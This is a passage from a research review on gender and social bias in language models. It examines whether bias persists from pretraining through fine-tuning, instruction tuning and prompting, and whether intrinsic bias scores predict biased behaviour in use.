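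Freezing helped less here than in Webster and colleagues' experiments. On Gab, it lowered the false positive gap from 12.23 to 7.82 but made the detector less accurate. On the tweets, it cut accuracy on African American English from 81.24% to 64.80%. Jin and colleagues suspect that a frozen model can't learn the new task well and relies on simple cues, such as individual words.

They also investigated why the correction lasts. During the second round, they tracked φ for the group names and its gradient, which indicates how readily φ changes when the weights change. Both were small at the start in the corrected model, so the first updates hardly changed how much it relied on the group names, and both stayed small throughout training.

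### Testing the bias transfer hypothesis

Steed and colleagues altered RoBERTa in several ways before fine-tuning and checked whether this changed the finished classifiers. The first task was Bias in Bios, with the pronouns removed. The second was to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and they checked for errors on 50 identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim".

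Before fine-tuning, they measured occupational bias by comparing how likely the model was to put "she" or "he" in sentences like "___ is a nurse". For the identity terms, they had the model complete sentences such as "My gay sibling is ___" and scored how negative the completions were. After fine-tuning, they compared true positive rates for men's and women's biographies, and false positive rates for comments with different identity terms.

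They made three kinds of change to the model. They added random noise to its word vectors, or replaced all the pretrained weights with random ones, or applied SentDebias, a post-hoc method that subtracts the gender directions from a finished model's vectors:

$$\hat{h} = h - \gamma \sum_{j=1}^{k} \langle h, v_j \rangle v_j$$

Here *h* is the original vector and $v_1$ to $v_k$ are the directions that carry most of the gender information. The standard method sets γ to 1. Steed and colleagues varied it from −50 to 50 to add bias as well as remove it.

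The table shows how closely each altered model's pattern of bias matched the unaltered model's. A correlation near 1 means that both models treated the same occupations or identity terms relatively well or badly.

| Change | Biographies, before fine-tuning | Biographies, after | Comments, before fine-tuning | Comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights (no pretraining) | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
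| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| SentDebias, γ = 50 | 0.87 | 0.96 | – | – |

The first row shows that the fine-tuning data alone can produce bias. A model with random weights starts with no learned stereotypes, yet after fine-tuning on biographies it favoured men and women in almost the same occupations as the pretrained model did.

These correlations compare only the pattern of bias, so they would stay the same if every gap shrank by half. For biographies, though, the sizes of the gaps also changed little. At every strength of SentDebias, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. For comments, noise or random weights slightly reduced the typical bias, but not the largest biases, such as the one against "gay". The comment classifier with random weights was only 67.4% accurate,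 compared with 94.3% for the pretrained one, so it is weak evidence of how a usable system would behave.

**Fine-tuning data and the remaining disparities.** In the unaltered model, bias before and after fine-tuning was moderately correlated, at 0.43 for biographies and 0.59 for comments. This could mean that one causes the other, or that the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data contain the same stereotypes. To separate the two, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression:

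$$\log \text{TPB}_{m,y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{PRB}_{m,y,s} + \beta_2\,\pi_y + f_s + c_m$$

TPB is the true positive rate for women in occupation *y* divided by the rate for men. PRB is how strongly model *m* preferred "she" to "he" for that occupation before fine-tuning, measured with template sentence *s*. The share of women among the occupation's fine-tuning biographies is $\pi_y$, and the terms *f* and *c* allow for differences between templates and between models.

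Across the pretrained models, the coefficient for an occupation's share of women ($\beta_2$) was 0.633, and the coefficient for the pronoun preference ($\beta_1$) was −0.018. A share of women ten percentage points higher corresponded to a relative true positive rate for women about 6.5% higher. SentDebias's reduction of the pronoun preference for "nurse" corresponded to a change of 0.5% in that rate. In the unaltered model, the pronoun preference alone explained 3% of the variation, and adding the share of women raised this to 50%. These figures are less precise than they look, because the 140 data points come from only 28 occupations.

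The regression for comments gives more support to the bias transfer hypothesis. An increase of one standard deviation in the negativity of the model's completions was associated with a 3.7% higher false positive rate, compared with 6.3% for a ten-point increase in the share of a term's mentions that were toxic. In the unaltered model, the coefficient for negativity hardly changed when Steed and colleagues controlled for the fine-tuning data, from 0.569 to 0.591. So the fine-tuning data predicted more of the bias but didn't account for the link with pretraining. With a second measure of the model's bias before fine-tuning, the link was weaker and not statistically significant.

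Steed and colleagues tested whether the share of women in each occupation caused the gap by discarding fine-tuning biographies until each occupation had as many women as men. The pattern of bias in pretrained RoBERTa was almost the same as before, with a correlation of 0.94. They point out that balancing the data changes how many women appear in each occupation, but not how writers describe them.

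They also deleted every comment that mentions an identity term from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model's pattern of bias still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original, while the correlation for the model with random weights fell to 0.09. The pretrained model even classed the single word "gay" as toxic. It must have learned much of this from the pretraining text, since the fine-tuning data no longer contained the word. This is good evidence that bias can transfer, although people usually cite the paper as evidence against transfer.

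None of these experiments tested debiased pretraining. Noise damages the word vectors at random, and SentDebias alters a model that has already been pretrained. Skipping pretraining removes the stereotypes along with everything else the model would have learned, so it learns about surgeons only from biased biographies. A model pretrained to have weaker gender associations, but still able to represent what surgeons do, might rely less on gender when fine-tuned on the same biographies. Steed and colleagues state that they did not pretrain any models from scratch, so their results can't rule this out.

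### Fine-tuning CDA models on biographies and comments

Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, came closer to the missing test by fine-tuning the CDA versions of BERT and ALBERT that Webster and colleagues had released. They used online comments from a competition run by Jigsaw, a Google company, and biographies from Bias in Bios for 14 occupations, the seven with the most women and the seven with the most men.

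They fine-tuned each model on the original data and on data with a gender-swapped copy of every example, including swapped names. They measured the gaps in error rates between men and women, and how much the predicted probability changed on average when they swapped the gendered words and names in a test example. This average change is "response to a swap" in the table, where lower is better in every row.

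| Measure and fine-tuning data | BERT, public | BERT, CDA | ALBERT, public | ALBERT, CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, true positive gap: original data | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.138 | 0.142 |
| Biographies, true positive gap: swapped copies added | 0.122 | 0.116 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| Biographies, response to a swap: original data | 0.051 | 0.047 | 0.060 | 0.063 |
| Biographies, response to a swap: swapped copies added | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
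| Comments, false positive gap: original data | 0.118 | 0.114 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| Comments, false positive gap: swapped copies added | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| Comments, response to a swap: original data | 0.116 | 0.115 | 0.143 | 0.139 |
| Comments, response to a swap: swapped copies added | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.011 |

On the original data, the CDA models differed little from the public ones on any measure. The most surprising result is their response to swapping gendered words, because CDA pretraining should teach a model to treat "he" and "she" alike. Almost none of that effect remained after fine-tuning on ordinary biographies or comments.

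Adding swapped copies to the fine-tuning data worked much better. Tokpo and colleagues found the smallest true positive gaps on biographies when they combined this with CDA pretraining, and recommend using both. But CDA pretraining reduced the gap by only about another 0.006, and the standard deviations were 0.01 to 0.02. For comments, the combination gave a smaller false positive gap in BERT and a larger one in ALBERT.

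The researchers also checked how much gender information the CDA models contained before fine-tuning. They trained a classifier to tell the vectors of female words from those of male words, then applied it to stereotyped words like "nurse" and "engineer" in sentences without gendered words. Its predictions matched the stereotype 78% of the time for public BERT and 75% for the CDA version, so CDA had left most of the information in place. In ALBERT, CDA lowered the figure from 83% to 63%, but the gap on biographies still didn't shrink. Failure to remove the stereotype in pretraining therefore can't fully explain why the gap remained after fine-tuning.

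Tokpo and colleagues also criticise the way Steed and colleagues measured bias before fine-tuning. SentDebias changes only the vectors that come out of the model, so a test that predicts "he" or "she" from those vectors will give a low score even if the stereotypes inside the model are intact. In Tokpo and colleagues' check, the classifier still predicted the stereotype 76% of the time after SentDebias. Steed and colleagues may therefore have fine-tuned a model that had lost little of its bias, which could explain why the results hardly changed.

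### Correcting the bias during fine-tuning

In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) used BERT to repeat much of Steed and colleagues' study. Noise and random weights again made little difference to the pattern of bias. Balancing the number of men and women in each occupation also made little difference.

They then looked for words other than pronouns that reveal gender in the biographies. They ranked the vocabulary by how close each word's BERT vector was to those of "he" and "she", and deleted the top 75 words from the fine-tuning data. The gap between men and women shrank in every occupation for pretrained BERT. It also shrank when they chose the words by projection on the gender direction in word2vec, the same direction Bolukbasi and colleagues used for post-hoc debiasing.

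This suggests that the gap comes largely from wording, which neither CDA nor evening out the numbers changes much. Baksi and colleagues don't discuss whether deleting the words made the classifier less accurate. Their paper is also inconsistent about pretrained models. According to the abstract, slight changes to the fine-tuning data have a significant effect on bias after pretraining, but the list of findings limits such effects to models without pretraining.

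Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, argue that changing pretraining is too expensive for large models and propose a different training objective for fine-tuning. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a model can do well overall while doing badly on a small group. Distributionally robust optimization minimises the error on whichever group has the largest:

$$\theta' = \text{argmin}_{\theta}\; \max_{g \in G}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta), y)\big]$$

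Here θ is the model's weights, *G* is the set of groups, $P_g$ is the data for group *g*, and ℓ is the loss on an example *x* with the correct answer *y*. The RobustDebias method uses a small extra network to sort the training sentences into six groups, and gives more weight to kinds of bias that are rare in the data. It then trains the model on the sentences with the largest errors in each group.

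The training text comes from HolisticBias template sentences. The program hides a word such as "dads" and the model has to fill it in. The table uses StereoSet to compare RobustDebias with ordinary training on the same 157,076 sentences about gender, race and religion.

| Model | Stereotype score, ordinary | Stereotype score, RobustDebias | Language score, ordinary | Language score, RobustDebias |
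|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.15 | 52.25 | 83.78 | 85.35 |
| RoBERTa | 65.13 | 54.91 | 89.12 | 89.95 |
| DistilBERT | 59.15 | 53.78 | 85.63 | 87.61 |
| ALBERT | 62.35 | 55.92 | 87.63 | 87.69 |

All four stereotype scores moved much closer to the ideal of 50, and the models' language ability didn't decline. Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once per method, but the improvement is large and consistent. They say their method needs no word lists, although HolisticBias itself uses a list of 594 descriptions of people.

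These are intrinsic scores for models that fill in missing words. A developer who wants to classify biographies would have to fine-tune the model again, and the CDA models lost their advantage at that step.

### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that gender helps with some tasks more than others. Suppose that a training set has equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, that 90% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons are women, and that a short biography would fit either job equally well. If the biography says "she", "nurse" is right 82% of the time (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2)). If it says "he", "nurse" is right only 11% of the time. A model can therefore become more accurate by using gender, even if it started with no stereotypes.

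Judging whether two sentences mean the same thing seldom requires a guess like this, so fine-tuning on STS-B is less likely to make a model relearn the stereotype. That would explain why the effect of CDA lasted through fine-tuning on STS-B but not on biographies. STS-B is also a small dataset, so fine-tuning on it probably changes the model less than training on hundreds of thousands of biographies.

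The imbalance between men and women can't be the only cause, because the gap remained after Steed and colleagues removed that imbalance. The choice of measure explains more. The sentence similarity test and the fairscore both change who a text is about and check whether the model responds differently. The true positive gap compares real biographies of different people, and the wording of those biographies differs in many other ways.

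Tokpo and colleagues' results show that these two kinds of measure can differ widely. Adding swapped copies to the fine-tuning data lowered public BERT's response to a swap by 84% but its true positive gap by only 10%, so most of the gap doesn't depend on the swapped words. CDA pretraining swaps the same kind of words, so it could not have closed the gap even if its effect had lasted in full.

Whether debiasing lasts also depends on the type of correction. Jin and colleagues trained a model not to rely on group names when detecting hate speech, then tested it on hate speech from another source. The two tasks were similar, so what the model had learned was still useful. CDA pretraining only changes which words the model predicts near "he" and "she", which is less closely related to the decisions a classifier makes.

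For a developer with a particular task in mind, the evidence better supports correcting the fine-tuning data. In slides for the same study, Steed and colleagues recommend choosing data carefully at both stages, partly because simple fixes to the fine-tuning data may not remove a pretrained model's bias. Deleting the word "gay" from the fine-tuning data left the bias in place, which is a good reason not to ignore pretraining.

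There is little evidence on debiased pretraining itself. Tokpo and colleagues tested the same CDA models as Webster and colleagues, so their results all come from a single pretraining run for each design. Rebecca Qian and colleagues also trained only one FairBERTa at each size. A firmer answer would require pretraining several models from scratch on original text and several on altered text, with everything else the same, then fine-tuning them on tasks where gender information helps and tasks where it doesn't.

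## Do lower bias scores mean fairer behaviour in use?

Most of the evidence for training-time debiasing consists of intrinsic scores, such as WEAT and StereoSet, which are measured before a model performs any task. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov reviewed 36 papers on reducing gender bias and found that a third of them reported only intrinsic scores. These scores are quick to compute, and developers can't foresee every task a pretrained model will perform. But a lower score is useful only if it predicts fairer behaviour. Researchers have tested this by measuring both intrinsic bias and bias on tasks in many models and checking whether the two are correlated.

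### Making word vectors more and less biased

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, needed vectors with many levels of bias, so they added bias as well as removing it. In one method, they lowered bias by deleting some stereotyped sentences from the training text, such as those in which "she" is a housekeeper, and raised it by deleting some sentences that go against the stereotype. Their other method, Attract-Repel, adjusts finished vectors by pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. They had it treat "she" and "housekeeper" as antonyms to reduce bias, or as synonyms to increase it.

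One study used word2vec and fastText, a similar algorithm that builds each word's vector partly from shorter strings of letters. It used the resulting vectors to train systems for coreference resolution in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish. It then compared WEAT effect sizes with gaps in precision (the share of a system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

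Only coreference with word2vec showed a clear link, with a moderate positive correlation for both gaps. FastText showed no significant correlation. Hate speech in English showed no overall relationship because two opposite trends in recall cancelled out. The correlation was positive for vectors altered after training and negative for vectors trained on altered text. In Spanish, neither bias against women nor bias against migrants correlated positively with WEAT overall, although those tests used fewer sets of vectors.

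The choice of algorithm could reverse a bias. Before any treatment, the English detector's precision was ten points higher for hate speech aimed at men than at women when it used fastText, but four points lower when it used word2vec.

### Matching the words in both tests

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two kinds of test had measured different biases. The WEAT lists cover subjects like maths and the arts, while WinoBias covers occupations. A vector for "algebra" could be closer to male words than to female ones without affecting which person a system links "he" to.

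They therefore took the words for WEAT from the extrinsic tests. For coreference, these were the WinoBias occupations and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they picked words typical of hateful tweets and of tweets about or by each group. They compared 45 sets of vectors with different levels of bias. The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and F1, for word2vec and fastText together.

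| Extrinsic test | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with standard lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference (WinoBias) | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, men and women | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, Black and white dialects | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

For coreference, matching the words raised the correlation from almost zero to very high, but the treatment also differed between the two comparisons. Katô and Miyao altered the vectors with an expanded list of WinoBias words in the matched comparison and an expanded list of WEAT words in the other. The first treatment moves "physician" and "secretary" directly, so it is likely to change the results of any test built on those words, while the second may barely move them. The high correlations therefore show that WEAT can track coreference errors for words that a treatment targets, but not that it can predict errors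 for other words.

Even when the matched WEAT was zero, the best possible score, the coreference system still had a gap of about 0.1 in F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) between pro- and anti-stereotyped sentences. Katô and Miyao therefore warn against using WEAT in place of WinoBias.

One suggested reason that hate speech detection behaves differently is that a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful. A detector has to judge the whole message, while WEAT compares single words.

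### The same problem in language models

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 language models and found few significant positive correlations between bias scores for the models themselves and bias in their use. StereoSet scores for gender, for example, had a correlation of −0.32 with stereotypes in the text the models generated.

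Intrinsic bias scores also sometimes correlated better with behaviour in use when the two tests were matched. CEAT, an intrinsic measure that adapts WEAT to language models, uses pleasant and unpleasant words. When Cao and colleagues replaced these with toxic and non-toxic words, its correlation with gender differences in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91, but the correlation for race stayed at 0.41. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) likewise attributes the conflicting findings about whether bias carries over from a model to its uses to mismatched measures.

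How well an intrinsic score predicts extrinsic bias also depends on the text used to compute it. Orgad and Belinkov compared compression, an intrinsic score for how easily a classifier can extract gender from a model's internal vectors, with an extrinsic measure of bias in RoBERTa models fine-tuned to classify occupations. Compression explained 57% of the variation in extrinsic bias between models ($r^2$ = 0.567) when they computed it on the same biographies as the extrinsic measure, but almost none ($r^2$ = 0.025) when they computed it for the same models on WinoBias sentences. An intrinsic score may therefore be informative only when it uses text from the task, which is little help to someone pretraining a model for unknown tasks.

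Extrinsic scores also depend on the test text. Orgad and Belinkov correlated the gender gap in precision for each occupation with the share of women in that occupation. The correlation was 0.71 on the original biographies and −0.89 after they removed biographies from the test set until each occupation had as many women as men.

The precision gap between women and men can reverse when the test set changes, even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose a test set has 900 female and 100 male nurses, and a classifier recognises 80% of each. It also mistakes 100 women and 50 men in other jobs for nurses. Its precision is 88% for women (720 of 820) and 62% for men (80 of 130). If the tester keeps only 100 of the female nurses, and the classifier still recognises 80% of them, precision for women falls to 44% (80 of 180) while precision for men stays at 62%, so the gap now favours men.

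### Strong associations without unequal decisions

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight chat models for bias based on social class, using ten Chilean surnames associated with Santiago's elite, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The study collected 8,256 responses.

In the association test, each model divided 100 points among possible universities or types of school for a person with a given surname. All eight models gave high-status options more points when the surname was elite than when it was common. The difference ranged from 6.0 to 62.1 points and was significant in seven models. In the decision test, the models scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant appeared with an elite surname and with a common one, and all other details stayed the same.

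The surname made little difference to these scores. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, but its average scores for the two versions differed by only 0.01 points. In five models, the effect fell within the study's preset margin of 0.10 standard deviations. Two results were too imprecise to judge, and Llama 4 Maverick scored elite surnames slightly higher (by 0.095 standard deviations).

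Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.201 (*p* = 0.633). With so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship remains possible. Nearly all the decision effects were also close to zero, which left little for the associations to predict. The better evidence is that several models had a strong association but treated applicants almost equally. But the applications were artificial and contained clear evidence of merit, so a surname might matter more when a decision is less clear-cut. The planned robustness checks never ran because the project had passed its $6.75 budget limit.

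*Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found, in a Nepali context, that how strongly a model agreed with a stereotype poorly predicted how often its sentence completions matched that stereotype.

### Comparing a model before and after treatment

Correlations across different models don't show whether lowering one model's bias score makes that model fairer. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) tested this in *Debiasing isn't enough!* by further training each of seven masked language models in three separate ways: on gender-swapped text (CDA), with a higher dropout rate, and with a penalty on gender information in the model's vectors.

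All three treatments generally lowered the intrinsic scores. After fine-tuning, bias also fell on sentence similarity, but it rose on Bias in Bios and on a test of logical inference. In that test, the correct answer is that "The accountant ate a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "The man ate a bagel". Across all 28 models, treated and untreated, rank correlations between intrinsic scores taken before fine-tuning and task bias ranged from −0.20 to 0.53.

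Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, got a more encouraging result with the instruction-tuned models Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3. They adjusted the models after they had been trained, using questions like "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and penalising the difference between the probabilities of "women" and "men" as answers. Other terms in the objective favoured the less stereotyped answer and kept the model's other predictions close to those of the original model.

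They then fine-tuned the models to predict employment, income and credit risk from personal records, and measured gender gaps in positive predictions, error rates and accuracy. The gaps were smaller than in untreated models in 23 of 27 comparisons, with no significant loss of accuracy.

The improvements were much smaller than the fall in the intrinsic score. That score, the average difference between the two answers, fell by 85% to 93%, while on the income task the gap in positive predictions fell by only 2% to 3% and the gap in error rates by 7% to 11%. For credit risk, the gap in positive predictions more than doubled in Llama, from 0.050 to 0.118. The gains were statistically significant for positive predictions and error rates, but not for accuracy (*p* = 0.089). Arzaghi and colleagues don't claim that a larger fall in the intrinsic score brings a larger gain in fairness.

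The type of data may explain why this treatment helped when treatments tested on biographies did not. The records state each person's sex in phrases like "sex is Male", which resemble the wording that the treatment changed. In biographies, many other words also indicate gender.

### How a score can fall while behaviour stays the same

The simplest reason a bias score can fall further than the bias in use is that the treatment and the test share words. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, for example, built their treatment lists by adding related words to the WEAT's lists. Suppose a CV contains ten words that each lean male by 0.15, and a treatment reduces the lean of two of them to zero. A test that uses only those two words will detect no bias. But the average lean of the ten words has fallen only from 0.15 to 0.12, so a program that sorts CVs can still use 80% of the original signal.

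Noise can also lower a score by chance, or hide a real relationship between two tests. A test's reliability is how consistently it would order the same models if its questions were replaced by similar ones. If two tests have reliabilities $R_x$ and $R_y$, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is about

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, estimated these reliabilities for ten extrinsic tests on ten recent models. Reliability was 0.57 for WinoBias but 0.04 for a survey of workplace opinions. Even if those two tests measured exactly the same bias, their expected correlation would be only about 0.15.

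Eight of the ten tests detected gender bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no more than expected by chance (0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, *p* = 0.83). Guey and colleagues then added six weaker models, which made several tests more reliable, but the rankings still did not agree. They conclude that the tests measure different things. Several tests were still very unreliable, so noise may explain part of the disagreement. The direction of the bias is better evidence that the tests measure different things, since models mostly favoured women when they had to choose between job candidates but followed male stereotypes when they wrote freely.

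Technical settings also add noise to bias measurements. Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 complete the same five prompts at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of negative sentences from 4.6% to 15.6%.

Even when a lower score reflects a real reduction in bias, the system may be no fairer in use, because it can relearn the association from its task data. Kaneko and colleagues measured task bias every 500 steps during fine-tuning and found that it rose in both treated and untreated models. Some of that rise is expected, since a classifier that hasn't yet learned its task can't show much bias in performing it. But the task data also contained plenty of bias. The inference data had about 140,000 masculine words and 56,000 feminine ones.

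A model can relearn bias even when its word vectors are kept fixed. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept them fixed, but the layers above still learned from ordinary labelled text. This may be why Katô and Miyao's coreference system remained biased when its word vectors had a WEAT score of zero.

### Measurements that would be more convincing

A test is more informative when it resembles how people will use the system. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) had seven models write bedtime stories about children who grow up to do various jobs, profiles of imaginary software users, and short texts for people learning English. They counted how often the characters were male or female and compared the results with those from short, artificial tests.

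Lum and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 2 and found that the middle one was the least biased on all three artificial measures. When they applied the same kinds of measure to three writing tasks, that model was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons. Picking a model at random for each comparison would find the least biased one three times on average. Results on one writing task didn't predict results on another either, so a developer would need to test each use separately.

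The test should also include words that the treatment didn't use. Arzaghi and colleagues treated their models with questions about money, then found less bias on two other benchmarks that contained names and pronouns absent from the treatment. This is still an intrinsic result, but it is better evidence than a lower score on the treated words.

Abdullah X's design is a good starting point for testing decisions about people. Changing only the name in an application isolates its effect, and setting a margin in advance helps testers tell whether the effect is negligible or the study was too small to detect it. But a name swap misses bias carried by the rest of the wording, so testers also need real texts, with a balanced test set and several measures of error, as Orgad and Belinkov recommend.

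A debiased model's accuracy needs a similar check. In *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023), Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki found that debiasing changes a model's performance more than ordinary benchmarks show. These benchmarks may contain few gendered or stereotyped words, so a model can keep its overall score while getting worse at handling text about women or men.

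## Do biases from pretraining persist in instruction-tuned chat models?

A chat model begins as a pretrained next-word model. Its developers fine-tune it on example requests with good answers (instruction tuning), then train it to give answers that people prefer. The model therefore learns from several datasets, and a bias in its answers could come from any of them.

The stages also affect each other. Preference training often relies on a reward model, a network that scores answers as a human rater would, and developers usually build this from a pretrained model too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) shows that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma favour systematically different values, even after training on the same data. A bias from pretraining can therefore return through the reward model. Chat models can also influence pretraining. *How Does Alignment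 Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) points out that the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it.

### Swapping instruction data between models

To separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the instruction datasets of two pretrained models in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. OLMo-7B is normally tuned on Tulu-2, and T5-11B on Flan. They trained all four combinations of model and dataset, each with three random seeds. Biases should be similar among models that share a dataset if they come from instruction data, and among models that share a pretrained model if they come from pretraining.

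The biases in this experiment are mostly cognitive, not social. In the framing effect, for example, a model chooses a treatment with a "90% survival rate" over one with a "10% mortality rate". Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 biases by comparing models' answers to a neutral prompt with their answers to one with a biasing detail. They then split the models into two groups, either by dataset or by pretrained model, and computed a silhouette score for each split. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when models resemble their own group much more than the other.

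| Models grouped by | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, separate scores for each scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |

Grouping by pretrained model fits best, though its score of 0.104 is still low. Models with different pretraining were on average only 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining, so models within each group also differed a good deal. Grouping by pretrained model also fits best for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned on two shared datasets. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well, so the effect of "pretraining" here includes more than the effect of the training text.

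Some of the biases hardly showed before instruction tuning. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, T5's score went from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. After the swap, most of the T5 models still scored above zero and most of the OLMo models below it. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates a hidden tendency that instruction tuning brings out. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have missed this tendency.

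The grouping analysis pools all 32 biases, including stereotyping and in-group bias, so it gives only indirect evidence about social bias.

### Social bias before and after chat training

Yahia and colleagues measured social bias directly in OLMo 2 models at successive stages of training: instruction tuning, preference training with DPO, and a final round of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs stayed roughly level throughout, with small shifts for some kinds of bias. However, both tests compare the probabilities of whole sentences, while chat training mainly changes how a model responds to requests. A model could learn to reject a stereotype when a user asks about it and still assign the stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

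They also examined whether chat training changes how the network produces the preference. In a sentence such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", they added noise to the vector for "Italy", which disrupts the cue for the stereotype. They then restored the original internal vector at one position and layer, and calculated how much of the preference came back:

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{\text{LPD}_{\text{restored}} - \text{LPD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LPD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LPD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

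LPD is the average log-probability of the stereotyped sentences minus that of their opposites. If it is 0.30 in the clean run, 0.10 with noise and 0.20 after repairing one position, that position accounts for half of the effect. Yahia and colleagues also repaired the pretrained and chat versions of a model with vectors from each other. In three families of small models, largely the same parts mattered before and after chat training.

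*Bias after Prompting* compares pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the same models on WinoBias sentences. It measures selection bias, the difference between how often a model picks an occupation for a male pronoun and for a female one. Instruction tuning lowered the average across occupations from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral 7B and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon 40B. The pattern of stereotypes across occupations barely changed, with a correlation between the two versions' scores of 0.99 in Mistral and 0.98 in Falcon.

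Chat training can change the overall level of a bias much more than that. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3 write stories about workers in 15 occupations after each stage of training, using prompts that didn't state the worker's gender. A classifier inferred each character's gender from clues such as names and pronouns. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning.

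Even so, the occupational stereotypes persisted. Suppose that a pretrained model makes 20% of the workers in one occupation female and 80% in another. Multiplying the odds of a female worker by 3.14 in both raises the shares to 44% and 93%, but the occupations keep their order. The finished OLMo 3 gave most occupations a larger share of women than they have in the US workforce, except for those most heavily dominated by men.

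Gadhia and colleagues could not trace the shift to word counts. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in the instruction data, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men. Part of the first jump may come from the prompts, since the pretrained model had to continue a text while the others followed an instruction. Different prompts can't explain the further rises after DPO and reinforcement learning, because the prompts stayed the same across those stages.

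When the prompt did state a gender, chat training increased the variety of content in stories about men much more than in stories about women. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) similarly reports that when the prompt named a demographic group, instruction tuning generally raised the expertise scores of the model's text but left the groups in much the same order.

### Bias under prompting

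Most people prompt chat models rather than fine-tune them. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so there is more reason to expect a bias to carry over than in the experiments that fine-tuned BERT-type models. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this on WinoBias with two sizes of Llama 3, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. It measured selection bias first from the probabilities the models gave to possible next words, then from their answers to multiple-choice questions. The correlation between the two measures across occupations was at least 0.94 in every model.

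Mackraz and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, although their title calls them "pre-trained". Their result therefore shows that a chat model's bias persists when someone prompts it, but not that the bias came from pretraining. *Bias after Prompting*, a follow-up by the same team, partly addresses this by testing pretrained versions of Mistral and Falcon without instruction tuning, where the correlations were 0.96 to 0.98.

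The amount of bias changed more than its pattern. In Llama 3 70B, selection bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the model answered questions, even though the correlation was 0.94. Bias in the smaller Llama fell less, from 36.9% to 27.8%, and nearly all of what remained was in the harder WinoBias sentences, where grammar doesn't determine who the pronoun refers to.

Asking for fairness had little effect. An instruction to promote gender equality lowered the smaller Llama's bias from 27.8% to 25.8%, while an instruction to embrace misogyny raised it to 32.8%. *Bias after Prompting* describes stronger measures:

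- Replacing the key terms with neutral placeholders before asking the real question lowered the bias to 5.7%. In Mistral and Falcon, however, the correlation with the original bias stayed above 0.9.
- Stating the opposite of each stereotype, for instance that most flutists are men and most drummers are women, lowered the bias to 9.3%. A version with "all" instead of "most" lowered it only to 18.1%, because the model now did much better on anti-stereotyped sentences than on stereotyped ones.

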